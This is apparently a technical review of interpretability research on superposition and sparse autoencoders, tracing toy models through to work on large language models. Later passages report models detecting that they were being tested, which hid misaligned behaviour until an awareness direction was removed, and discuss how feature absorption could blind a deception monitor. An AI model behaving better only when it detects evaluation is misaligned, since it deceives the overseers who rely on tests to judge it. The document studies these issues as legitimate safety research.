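The input is a list of n numbers, and each number is a feature by definition. The authors thought of the list as the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Each number xᵢ is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

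h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network represents feature i as a direction, the column Wᵢ of the matrix W. It uses the same directions to write features into h and to read them out, so the overlap between two directions, Wᵢ · Wⱼ, measures how much of feature j leaks into the output for feature i. A positive bias b lets the network output the average value of a feature it doesn't store, which is the best available guess, and a negative bias can cancel small leaks into the output for a stored feature.

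Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

As a control, "Toy Models of Superposition" trained the same network without the ReLU. This linear model stored the m most important features at right angles and ignored the rest, however sparse the features were. The ReLU model did the same when the features were always active, but it could store more than m features when they were sparse. In one experiment, the network had to fit five features of differing importance into two dimensions. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four of them in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, as the corners of a pentagon.

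Elhage and colleagues explain the difference as a balance between two forces, which they call feature benefit and interference. Up to details, the loss of the linear model is

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j (W_j · W_i)².

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second grows whenever two directions overlap. In a linear model the second sum always cancels any gain from an extra feature. For the ReLU model, consider inputs in which only one feature is active, with value 1. The corresponding terms are

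Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

When only one feature is active, interference between two directions more than 90 degrees apart causes no error, because their overlap is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero. Interference can still cause errors when two or more features are active, but as the features become sparser, such inputs become rare much faster than inputs with one active feature.

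### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case, with two equally important features and one hidden dimension, shows the whole trade-off. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S, and when active, its value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

One option is to store the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The first feature comes back perfectly. For the second, the best the network can do is output its mean, p/2, so the expected squared error is the feature's variance. The mean of x² is p/3, which gives

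p/3 − p²/4.

The other option is to store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1] and no bias. The hidden number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). Suppose that only the first feature is active, at 0.6. Then h is 0.6, the outputs are 0.6 and 0, and there is no error at all. If the second feature is also active, at 0.5, then h is only 0.1 and the outputs are 0.1 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.5. In general, both outputs are wrong by the smaller of the two values. The square of the smaller of two random numbers between 0 and 1 averages 1/6, there are two outputs, and both features are active with probability p². The expected cost is therefore

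p²/3.

Storing both gives a lower loss when p²/3 < p/3 − p²/4, that is, when p < 4/7. A better choice of bias or vector lengths could only reduce the loss from storing both, so superposition gives the lower loss at least up to that point.

| Probability p that a feature is active | Cost of dropping one | Cost of storing both |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| 4/7 | 0.109 | 0.109 |
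| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.0033 | 0.000033 |

When features are active one time in a hundred, dropping one gives about a hundred times as much loss as storing both. Without the ReLU, each active feature produces a spurious negative value in the other output. Even with the best biases, W = [1, −1] then gives exactly twice the loss of dropping a feature, whatever p is, and changing the lengths of the feature vectors can't bring the loss below that of dropping one.

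Shi and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which each feature is either on or off and the network outputs 0, rather than the mean, for a dropped feature. They find that storing both features is better than dropping one when p is below 1/2. They also find that the share of each feature's variance explained by a ReLU readout from h approaches 100 per cent as the features become sparser, while the best linear readout never explains more than 50 per cent. A researcher using a linear method could therefore conclude that the features were barely present, although the network recovers them almost perfectly.

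### Sharp changes between strategies

At p = 4/7, the best weights jump from [1, −1] to [1, 0] or [0, 1], although the minimum loss changes continuously. Physicists call this kind of crossing a first-order phase change.

Elhage and colleagues mapped these changes by training networks with two features and one dimension. They varied how often the features were active and how important the second was, from a tenth to ten times the importance of the first. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the worst and averaged the others. The resulting phase diagram has three regions, in which the second feature is not stored, shares the dimension with the first, or has it to itself. Calculating the loss for each of the three simple weight settings gave a similar map. The same arithmetic as before shows that if the second feature has importance I, up to 1, storing both gives a lower loss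 than dropping the second when p < 4I/(2 + 5I). For equally important features the threshold is 4/7 again, but if the first is ten times as important as the second, it falls to 0.16. Interference hurts both features equally, so storing a much less important feature alongside the first is worthwhile only if the two are almost never active together.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated core experiments from an early draft, and the paper prints their comments. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out the biases, and found a solution missing from the draft. When both features are important and often active, the weights can settle near W₁ = W₂ = 1/√2, so the two features point the same way and the network can't tell them apart. The Redwood group found that the phase diagram looks quite different with other nonlinear functions in place of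 the ReLU, so there is better evidence that sharp boundaries exist than for where they lie.

### Fractions of a dimension

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to represent 400 equally important features in 30 dimensions, at different levels of sparsity. The number of dimensions per stored feature stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity, although they had expected it to fall smoothly as sparsity rose. The networks in that range had arranged their features in opposite pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

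They then measured each feature separately. The dimensionality of feature i is

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σ_j (Ŵᵢ · W_j)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator measures how fully the network represents the feature, and the denominator how many features share its direction. A feature with a direction to itself scores 1, and a feature that the network doesn't store scores 0. In a pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees and two more at 144 degrees, with overlaps of 0.31 and −0.81. The squares of these four overlaps add up to 1.5, and the direction's overlap with itself adds 1, so the dimensionality is 1/2.5, or 2/5. This is what one would expect from five features sharing two dimensions equally.

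The scores of the trained networks clustered at a few such fractions:

| Dimensionality | Arrangement | Features | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 |
| 2/3 | Triangle | 3 | 2 |
| 1/2 | Opposite pair | 2 | 1 |
| 2/5 | Pentagon | 5 | 2 |
| 3/8 | Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 |

The first three shapes have only negative overlaps, which the ReLU removes when a single feature is active. At most m + 1 directions in m dimensions can all point more than 90 degrees apart, so denser packings like the pentagon must include some positive overlaps. To handle these, the networks learned slightly negative biases, which remove small amounts of interference, and longer directions, which compensate for what the biases subtract. Negative overlaps can still lose information when several features are active. Shi and colleagues point out that if all three features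 of a triangle are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so no method of reading the hidden layer could distinguish this case from one with no active features.

Two- and three-dimensional shapes appeared in a 30-dimensional space because the networks divided it into small parts at right angles to each other, each with its own shape. Features in different parts don't interfere. For example, the networks fit five features into three dimensions by putting three in a triangle and two in an opposite pair along the remaining axis, rather than giving each feature 3/5 of a dimension. Several of the shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling charges arrange themselves on a sphere. This is because the interference term acts as a repulsion between directions when features are equally important and their vectors have fixed lengths.

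The exponential number of almost orthogonal directions overstates how many features a network can store this way, because it doesn't depend on how many features are active at once. A result from compressed sensing gives a tighter limit. Storing n features that are each active with probability p takes at least on the order of n × p × log(1/p) dimensions. At a given sparsity, the number of features can therefore grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although a network can store very many features per dimension when p is tiny.

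### Unequal and correlated features

Real features differ in importance and frequency, and many occur together. Elhage and colleagues said they were far from a full theory of such cases, but they found some regular patterns.

*Toy Models of Superposition* starts with five features arranged in a pentagon and varies how often one of them is active. When that feature becomes more frequent, the other four move away from it, and when it becomes rarer, they move closer. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the pentagon is no longer the best solution, and the best network drops the rare feature and arranges the other four in two opposite pairs.

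Training placed correlated features, which tend to be active together, at right angles whenever there was room, because frequent interference between them would increase the loss. In a network with ten dimensions and two groups of ten correlated features, each group formed an almost orthogonal set, and all the overlap was between the groups. When the features of a correlated pair couldn't be orthogonal, training placed them side by side, and when there was even less room, it merged them into one direction that represents their sum. In a two-dimensional network with three pairs of features, where the two features in each pair always occurred together, the six features formed a hexagon when they were active less than 5 per cent of the time. As they became more frequent, the pairs merged one after another, and above about 25 per cent all three had merged. Training placed features that never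 occur together in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference between them.

If a text about chemistry mainly activates features that belong together, those features may hardly overlap, and simple linear tools could work well on such texts. But the paper warns that this isn't enough for safety claims, which have to hold for every input.

### From directions back to neurons

The storage model can't by itself explain polysemantic neurons, because its hidden layer has no neurons in the relevant sense. *Toy Models of Superposition* calls an axis a neuron only if something in the network singles it out, as a ReLU does. The model's hidden layer has no nonlinear function, so rotating all the directions together would leave the output unchanged, and no axis is singled out.

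"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes networks with a ReLU on the hidden layer as well as the output. These had ten features and five neurons, and the paper shows the best of a thousand networks trained for each setting. When features were active at least half the time, every neuron represented a single feature. When they were active 20 to 50 per cent of the time, three neurons still represented one feature each, and the other two shared three features. Below 4 per cent, all five neurons were polysemantic, and each feature corresponded to a different one of the ten possible pairs of neurons.

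So the same training procedure can produce clean neurons, polysemantic neurons or a mixture, depending on how sparse the features are. A weakness of the model is that its hidden ReLU only hinders copying the input, so training finds weights that bypass it where possible. *Toy Models of Superposition* addresses this by training another network to compute absolute values, a task that needs the ReLU.

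### A possible cause of adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed very slightly to make a network go badly wrong. Elhage and colleagues noticed that superposition makes networks vulnerable to such attacks. Because feature directions overlap, the output for the first feature, which would otherwise depend only on the first input, also depends a little on many others. Almost all of these other inputs are zero in ordinary examples, but an attacker can change many of them at once, each in whichever way does the most harm, and the small effects add up.

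"Toy Models of Superposition" measured each network's vulnerability to the most damaging change to its input, limited to a tenth of the size of an average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training networks to resist such attacks reduced superposition, but removing it completely required large attacks, 80 per cent the size of the input.

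### What the authors expected to carry over

Elhage and colleagues thought that superposition and the mixture of monosemantic and polysemantic neurons would probably generalise to real networks, and that the link with adversarial examples might too. They were much less certain about the geometry, which they described as seeming "too elegant to be true", and about the jumps in features' fractional dimensionality that they saw during training.

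*Toy Models of Superposition* uses known facts about real networks as evidence for its toy model. Later layers of InceptionV1 detect more specific things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. Such features are rarer, so the toy model implies more superposition in those layers, and they do have more polysemantic neurons. Neurons in the first MLP layer of a transformer are extremely polysemantic. This makes sense if the layer helps distinguish the English word "die" from the German one, among other such distinctions, because each is seldom needed. But these facts were known before the model was built, and it was built because of polysemantic neurons, so agreement with them is a much weaker test than a correct prediction about something new.

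The doubts about the geometry were justified. Features still share dimensions after many changes to the toy model, but the shapes they form depend on the loss and the data. Shi and colleagues describe a related model by Adam Scherlis and colleagues, with a simpler, quadratic loss, in which many features can form one large block instead of separate triangles and pentagons. In that model, sharing helps only if a feature's kurtosis, a measure of how much it is concentrated in rare large values, exceeds 3. In 2026 another group found that correlated features can reinforce each other, and that their directions then form clusters and circles similar to those in language models. Some studies of language models have also found quantities that lie along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions, neither of which fits the idea of one straight direction per feature.

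### A test on scaling laws

Neural scaling laws describe how a language model's loss falls as a smooth power of its size. The most ambitious attempt to connect the toy model to large models, *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025), used almost the same network to study why this happens. Its main change was to make some features much more common than others, as some words are in a language. It also controlled superposition directly through weight decay. Ordinary weight decay, which shrinks the weights, led to weak superposition, while a reversed version that pushed every direction towards length 1 led to strong superposition.

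With weak superposition, a network of width m stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the features it ignores. If the i-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the loss falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1). When α is 1.5, the network has to be four times as wide to halve its loss. The loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do.

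With strong superposition, the network stores every feature, and the loss comes from interference between features whose directions overlap. A direction of length 1 in m dimensions has m components whose squares add up to 1, so its squared overlap with another direction chosen at random is 1/m on average. Even the best possible arrangement of very many directions can't get the largest squared overlap much below that. The loss therefore falls as 1/m, and a network four times as wide has a quarter of the loss. Liu and colleagues found this in the toy model for three quite different patterns of feature frequency, except when the frequencies were very unequal, with α above about 1.5. The loss then fell faster, roughly as 1/m^(2(α−1)), a rule they observed but didn't fully derive.

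They compared this with four families of open language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and took its direction from the unembedding matrix, which produces the scores for the next token. The squared overlaps between these directions fell roughly as 1/m. Token frequencies had an α close to 1, inside the range where the toy model gives a loss of 1/m. Text is never fully predictable, so part of the loss doesn't depend on model size. After allowing for that part, the loss fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for Chinchilla, a set of models from DeepMind, implied a power of 0.88 ± 0.06.

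Getting so close to 1 is impressive for a network with one weight matrix and no language in it. Few toy models in interpretability have produced a number that researchers could compare with large models. But it is unclear how much the result shows about superposition. In a model with 50,000 tokens and a few thousand dimensions, the token directions must overlap whatever the model learns, and random directions would also give the 1/m trend in the overlaps. The loss is better evidence, but the models in these families become deeper as they become wider, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the intermediate layers must contribute to the loss. They suggest that this contribution may shrink at a similar rate, which would keep the total close to 1/m even if superposition were not the only cause. They also don't know why language models show strong superposition without the reversed weight decay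 that was necessary in the toy model. Shi and colleagues add that the study measured no intermediate layers, and call for tests of whether interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature frequencies are altered.

If the explanation is right, it is awkward for interpretability. Liu and colleagues recommend encouraging superposition so that small models can match larger ones, whereas Elhage and colleagues had wanted to get rid of it. A penalty on the hidden activations was enough to remove it from their toy models, but this raised the loss, and they expected that removing it from a competitive language model would greatly harm performance.

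### Later work on adversarial examples

Controlled experiments also support the link between superposition and adversarial attacks. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Stevinson and colleagues of small classifiers that squeeze their input through a narrow layer. One can use the overlaps between feature directions in such a network to calculate which small change to the input will do most to make it confuse one class with another. Attacks found by ordinary search pointed in nearly the same direction as the calculated change, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97. When the narrow layer was wide enough to give every class its own direction, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

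In the original paper, Elhage and colleagues suggested that superposition could explain why attacks designed for one network often work on another, if correlations in the data determine which features overlap. Stevinson and colleagues made the correlations in their data progressively more restrictive, so that separately trained networks arrived at more similar arrangements of features. The success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5 to 98 per cent. This result is a better test of the toy model than its fit with polysemantic neurons, because the 2022 experiments did not examine whether attacks transfer between networks.

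Results for full-scale image networks are less clear, because nobody can count their features directly. In one study, networks that were more robust to attack were also easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. Another group estimated the number of features differently and found that it could rise as a network became more robust. On this evidence, superposition can make a network vulnerable, but we don't know how much it contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks, and other theories explain adversarial examples without it.

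### Still a hypothesis in language models

Four years after the toy model, Barez and colleagues write that superposition in large language models "remains a hypothesis, not an established fact". Researchers still often treat it as settled.

Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Suppose two features lie at right angles, each on its own neuron, and both directions are rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the directions are still orthogonal, so the features don't interfere. Shi and colleagues use this example to argue for defining superposition by the directions of features and whether the features can be read back, rather than by how neurons respond. Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. In a 2024 study, Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights sometimes tied several features to the same neuron, and training left them there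 even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

Sparse autoencoders have extracted millions of directions from language models. Many have a clear meaning, and some demonstrably affect behaviour. The number of directions is not a direct count of features, because the researcher chooses the size of an autoencoder's dictionary. Barez and colleagues also note that such methods can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition.

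A more intuitive argument from Elhage and colleagues is that language models store facts about people of very modest fame, and presumably about more such people than the models have neurons. This shows that a model can distinguish more things than it has neurons, but not that each thing has its own direction. For example, eight neurons, one for each of four shapes and four colours, can represent any of the sixteen combinations without superposition. A model might likewise represent an obscure chemist as a combination of properties that many people share. It is unclear how much a model could represent this way, since a model that can give the chemist's date of birth must store something specific to that person.

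Superposition is still the most natural explanation of what researchers see inside language models, and it would be surprising if their internal layers had none. But the evidence doesn't include an experiment that could have counted against it. Elhage and colleagues proposed one in the original paper, predicting less superposition in mixture-of-experts models. These models run only a few blocks of neurons on any given input, so extra neurons add little computation and there is less reason for features to share them. Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of this prediction and found none.

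## Sparse autoencoders: from synthetic data to large language models

Researchers began trying to undo superposition before there was proof of it in language models. In their 2022 paper, Elhage and colleagues named three approaches: building models without superposition, leaving a model unchanged and searching afterwards for an "overcomplete" set of directions (more directions than dimensions), and altering a model just enough to make that search easier. A group at OpenAI has since tried something close to the first approach by training language models in which most weights are zero, but found it hard to keep such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

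Most researchers chose to search for features after training, since this works on existing models, and this led them to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026) treats the path from hypothesis to toy experiment to practical tool as a pattern worth repeating. SAEs turned out to have serious faults, and toy models helped explain several of them.

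### Learning a dictionary

Dictionary learning takes many vectors and looks for a set of directions, called the dictionary, such that each vector is a sum of only a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used the idea in 1996 to study how the brain might represent images. If the activations in a language model's layer are sums of a few active features, the same procedure might find those features.

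An SAE does this with a small network that has one very wide hidden layer. Its hidden units are often called latents, which helps to keep them apart from the model's true features. Given an activation vector x, latent i computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

and the SAE then rebuilds the vector as

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ.

Here dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, and the e's, c's and b are other numbers that the SAE learns. Training minimises the average of

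‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

over a very large number of activation vectors. The first term is the error of the reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, makes every activation costly, so that most latents are at zero for any one input. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, prevents the SAE from avoiding the penalty with tiny activations and very long directions. The researcher chooses λ, which sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy.

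The formula doesn't include the true features, so a low loss means only that the dictionary describes the activations compactly. The penalty also makes the SAE's reconstructions too small. Suppose a single latent with activation a has to reproduce the number 2, and λ and the length of the latent's direction are both 1. The loss is (2 − a)² + a, which is lowest at a = 1.5, so the reconstruction is 25% too small.

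### A test with a known answer

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge, at the AI safety company Conjecture, began by testing the method on synthetic data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They drew random directions to serve as features, twice as many as there were dimensions, and made each activation vector by adding up a few of them at random strengths. Some features were much more common than others, and some tended to occur together.

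To score a trained SAE, they took each true feature, found the learned direction closest to it, and averaged the similarities. With G true features g₁, g₂ and so on, the score is

(1/G) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(dᵢ, gⱼ).

A score of 1 would mean that every true feature had an exact match. The SAEs recovered the true features almost completely, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary. The researchers had thought it quite possible that an SAE would reconstruct the data well using the wrong directions. Recovery was this good only when λ was between about 0.03 and 0.3 in their set-up. When λ was too low, an SAE could still reconstruct the data well while recovering the features poorly.

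Nobody can calculate this score for a real model, so the team looked for signs of success that don't require knowing the true features, and tested them on the synthetic data. Dead latents, which never activate, appeared when the dictionary was too large or λ was too high. The loss barely changed across the right range of λ. Two dictionaries of different sizes agreed most when the smaller one was the right size, because only one dictionary is correct and incorrect ones can differ in many ways.

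Sharkey and colleagues then trained SAEs on a six-layer language model, where the signs no longer gave a clear answer. Even the largest dictionaries had no dead latents, and dictionaries of different sizes often contained quite different directions. The team's possible explanations included noise, dictionaries that were still too small, and real features having no single consistent direction. They also very tentatively estimated that the model, whose vectors have 256 numbers, had over 100,000 features. Sharkey later suspected that the SAEs had not trained for long enough, and regretted publishing the estimate because many people had read too much into it. In April 2023, researchers on the project reported results from a tiny language model, with vectors of 16 numbers, that looked much more like those from the toy model.

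### From one layer to Claude 3 Sonnet

Two teams took up the method in 2023. One, led by Hoagy Cunningham and supervised by Sharkey, found latents that were on average easier to interpret than neurons, according to an automated score. The other, led by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic, studied a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. The team trained SAEs with between 512 and about 131,000 latents on activations from 8 billion data points. The latents included one for Hebrew text and one for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits.

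In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) tested whether the method would work on a model in commercial use. They applied it to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, training SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations.

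One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and others to sarcasm, errors in code or deception. Many responded to the same idea in several languages, and to pictures of it, although the team had trained the SAEs only on text. When the team raised or lowered a latent's activation, the model's output often changed in a way that matched the latent's label.

Recovery could not be measured in the large language model, because its true features were unknown. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that their list of features was incomplete and that they had no rigorous test of whether it matched the model's own computations. In the largest dictionary, 65 per cent of the latents were dead, leaving about 12 million live ones. On the toy data, that many dead latents could have meant that the dictionary was larger than the set of features. The Anthropic team thought better training might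 reduce the number, and without the true features it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

### Absorption and hedging

Latents also change when the dictionary grows. Greenspan and colleagues give the example of a "scientist" latent that splits into separate latents for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. This would be harmless if the general latent remained intact alongside the specific ones, but David Chanin and colleagues showed in 2024 that it often remains but fails to activate on some inputs it should cover, a fault they called feature absorption.

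Take a general feature, "bird", with direction b, and a special case, "penguin", with direction q. Both directions have length 1 and are at right angles. A text about a sparrow gives the activation vector b. A text about a penguin gives b + q, because a penguin is also a bird. Two dictionaries can reproduce both vectors exactly:

| Text | Vector | Separate latents for b and q | Absorbing dictionary |
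|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow | b | "bird" at 1 | "bird" at 1 |
| Penguin | b + q | "bird" at 1, "penguin" at 1 | "penguin" at 1.41 |
| Penalty for the penguin text | | 2 | 1.41 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the direction of the "penguin" latent is (b + q)/√2, which already includes "bird". The "bird" latent computes ReLU(b · x − q · x), which is 1 for the sparrow and 0 for the penguin. The reconstruction is just as good and the penalty is lower, so training moves towards a "bird" latent that ignores penguins.

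Chanin's group found the same thing in a language model with a spelling task. A latent that seemed to mean "this word starts with S" did not activate on "short", where a latent for that particular word encoded the first letter instead. They then reproduced the effect in a toy model, where they knew that the general feature was present and the SAE had missed it. This matters for safety because someone who monitors a "deception" latent would want it to activate on every kind of deception. Absorption would stop it from activating on special cases, and the examples where it did activate would show no sign of the problem.

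A larger λ favors absorption more strongly, but a smaller dictionary doesn't solve the problem. In 2025 Chanin and colleagues described feature hedging, which occurs when an SAE has too few latents for correlated features. Suppose there is room for only one latent, one bird text in ten is about a penguin, and bird texts are rare enough that we can ignore the constant b in the SAE's formula. We also leave out the penalty. If the latent points exactly along "bird", it reproduces the sparrow texts perfectly but misses q in every penguin text, for an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting it about 6 degrees towards "penguin" lowers the error to 0.089, but adds a small "penguin" component to the reconstruction of every sparrow text.

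So an SAE that is too small mixes the special case into the general one, while an SAE large enough to separate them tends to leave the special case out of the general one. Both faults follow from the training objective and would remain with unlimited data. Sharkey's test included correlated features, but none that occurred only when another did, as a penguin feature occurs only with a bird feature. Results on synthetic data depend heavily on such choices. The SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which used a different set-up, did far worse than Sharkey's.

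Even when an SAE's features have labels that make sense to people, they may not reflect anything the model learned. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) compares SAEs for trained transformers with SAEs for transformers whose weights are still random. The usual quality scores were broadly similar, even though the random transformers had learned nothing, so a good score can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

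### Interference weights

Even with a perfect dictionary, researchers trying to explain a computation would still need to know how features in one part of a model affect features or outputs in another. They can multiply the weight matrices by the feature directions to get "virtual weights", one for each pair of features. But where directions overlap, some of these weights are only by-products of superposition, called interference weights.

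Olah and colleagues treated the 2022 storage model as a very simple circuit that should copy every feature to its own output. Ideally, the weight from each feature to itself would be 1 and all other weights would be 0. The model's virtual weights are instead WᵀW, so every overlap between two different features, such as the 0.31 and −0.81 in the pentagon, is an interference weight.

Interference weights can be defined more generally as the difference between the actual weights and the ideal ones, or as the weights that can be removed individually without raising the loss. Olah and colleagues used the second definition for most of their experiments. They also trained the same toy model twice from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two networks were unrelated. Anthropic researchers had seen a similar pattern when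 they compared two small language models, which was partly why they suspected interference.

Neither definition is practical for a large model, because ten million features have a hundred trillion possible connections, too many to test one by one. The team therefore used the toy model to try measures that need less computation, such as a weight's average effect, and found them promising for picking out the weights that matter most to the loss.

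In August 2026 Anthropic followed this with *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, which describes a one-layer transformer trained on text, with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and vectors of 256 numbers. The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after "IN". Yet the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output is for "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. There would be no reason for it to be large if the virtual weights had been trained directly. The concept of interference weights and the way of measuring them came from the toy model, and both worked in this language model.

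The follow-up is less encouraging about how much this helps. Removing the 70 per cent of virtual weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.1. But the full set had about 331 million virtual weights, while the transformer had 2.9 million parameters. Even among the most effective virtual weights, the helpful ones outnumbered the transformer's parameters, so the explanation was still larger than the model it explained. The team suspects that a better set of features would make the explanation smaller.

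### Two laboratories change course

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and in 2025 it reported negative results from using them in practical tasks. The team had expected a classifier built from a few interpretable latents to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary linear probe, which fits one direction to labelled examples. But the probe did better at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Using SAEs to make models forget dangerous knowledge also went poorly, and the team moved most of its effort elsewhere.

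In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had stopped pursuing complete reverse-engineering and would choose problems by how much they mattered for the safety of advanced AI. They were disappointed with progress on complete reverse-engineering, both their own and other people's. The part of the activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct showed no sign of disappearing. Meanwhile, models had begun to behave in ways that were worth studying directly, often over long chains of reasoning and tool use that existing methods handle badly.

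They also criticised their own measure of success. For months they had tried to get better reconstructions at a given level of sparsity, without knowing what a better reconstruction was useful for. They now recommend working on "proxy tasks", practical problems with a clear result, and trying the simplest method first. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0 per cent, apparently because the model could detect when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. The direction that worked best came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did not improve on it.

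Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had mainly aimed to explain models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety within about 18 months. Although explaining a model's mechanisms completely has proved difficult, Lindsey's reasons mostly concern what safety work currently needs. Models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output. Investigators also need to know why models acted as they did in serious incidents, including attacks on real computer systems.

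*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model took a situation for a test without saying so. The descriptions are much easier to use than a list of millions of latents, but the training objective rewards reconstruction and doesn't directly require them to be true. SAE training also rewards reconstruction without directly requiring the latents to match the model's real features, and it took toy models with known features to show how much could go wrong as a result.

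The DeepMind team still recommends SAEs for finding things that nobody thought to look for, such as the internal signals that indicate whether a model knows facts about a person. It describes full reverse-engineering as one of several approaches that might succeed, and doesn't ask everyone to stop pursuing it. Anthropic was still developing SAEs in June 2026, when its *Circuits Updates* included a new variant.

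The case for continuing the ambitious programme depends partly on how much time is available. The DeepMind team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. A commenter on the team's post objects that people can rarely predict how the most important discoveries will be used, and asks what would have happened if Newton or Darwin had considered only plans that would work within a decade. This is a fair point about basic science, but it doesn't help anyone choose which line of basic research to continue. The better argument for seeking a full account is that a claim that a model has no hidden dangerous behaviour also covers cases nobody thought of, while a practical tool can be checked only on the cases its makers thought of.

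### Did the toy model mislead the field?

In the basic version of the 2022 model, features are independent, sparse and one-dimensional. Nick Cammarata, who helped to start the research on circuits in image networks, now thinks the field misread the evidence that made this picture convincing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata (2026) returns to InceptionV1, where almost none of the neurons in the last layer had seemed interpretable. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer were interpretable. Cammarata also found that each neuron in a smaller version of the network covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car, rather than a mix of unrelated things.

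The basic toy model can't use that solution because its features have nothing in common. When it has too few dimensions, it can only drop features or let them overlap. Real features often resemble each other, and a network can save dimensions by grouping them. If Cammarata is right, assuming that features are independent made superposition look more necessary than it was, and researchers built a second network to untangle what they could have read directly.

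Studies of language models give some support for this. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Setting the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Most neurons had a single main role, and short descriptions written by AI agents could be used to predict, with 95 per cent accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage rather than on random text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used neurons to steer open models and found them about as effective as methods that need training. For detecting harmful text, neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

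These results weaken the case for SAEs more than the case for superposition. They concern the neurons in MLP layers, and mostly their strongest activations. Cammarata acknowledges that the share of neurons with one function depends on the threshold chosen and on what counts as one thing. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet instead decomposed the vectors that pass between layers, where no axis is singled out as a neuron. Anthropic's tiny transformer has to fit 4,096 tokens into 256 dimensions, and overlapping directions would be expected to produce useless connections like the one from "IN" to "utions".

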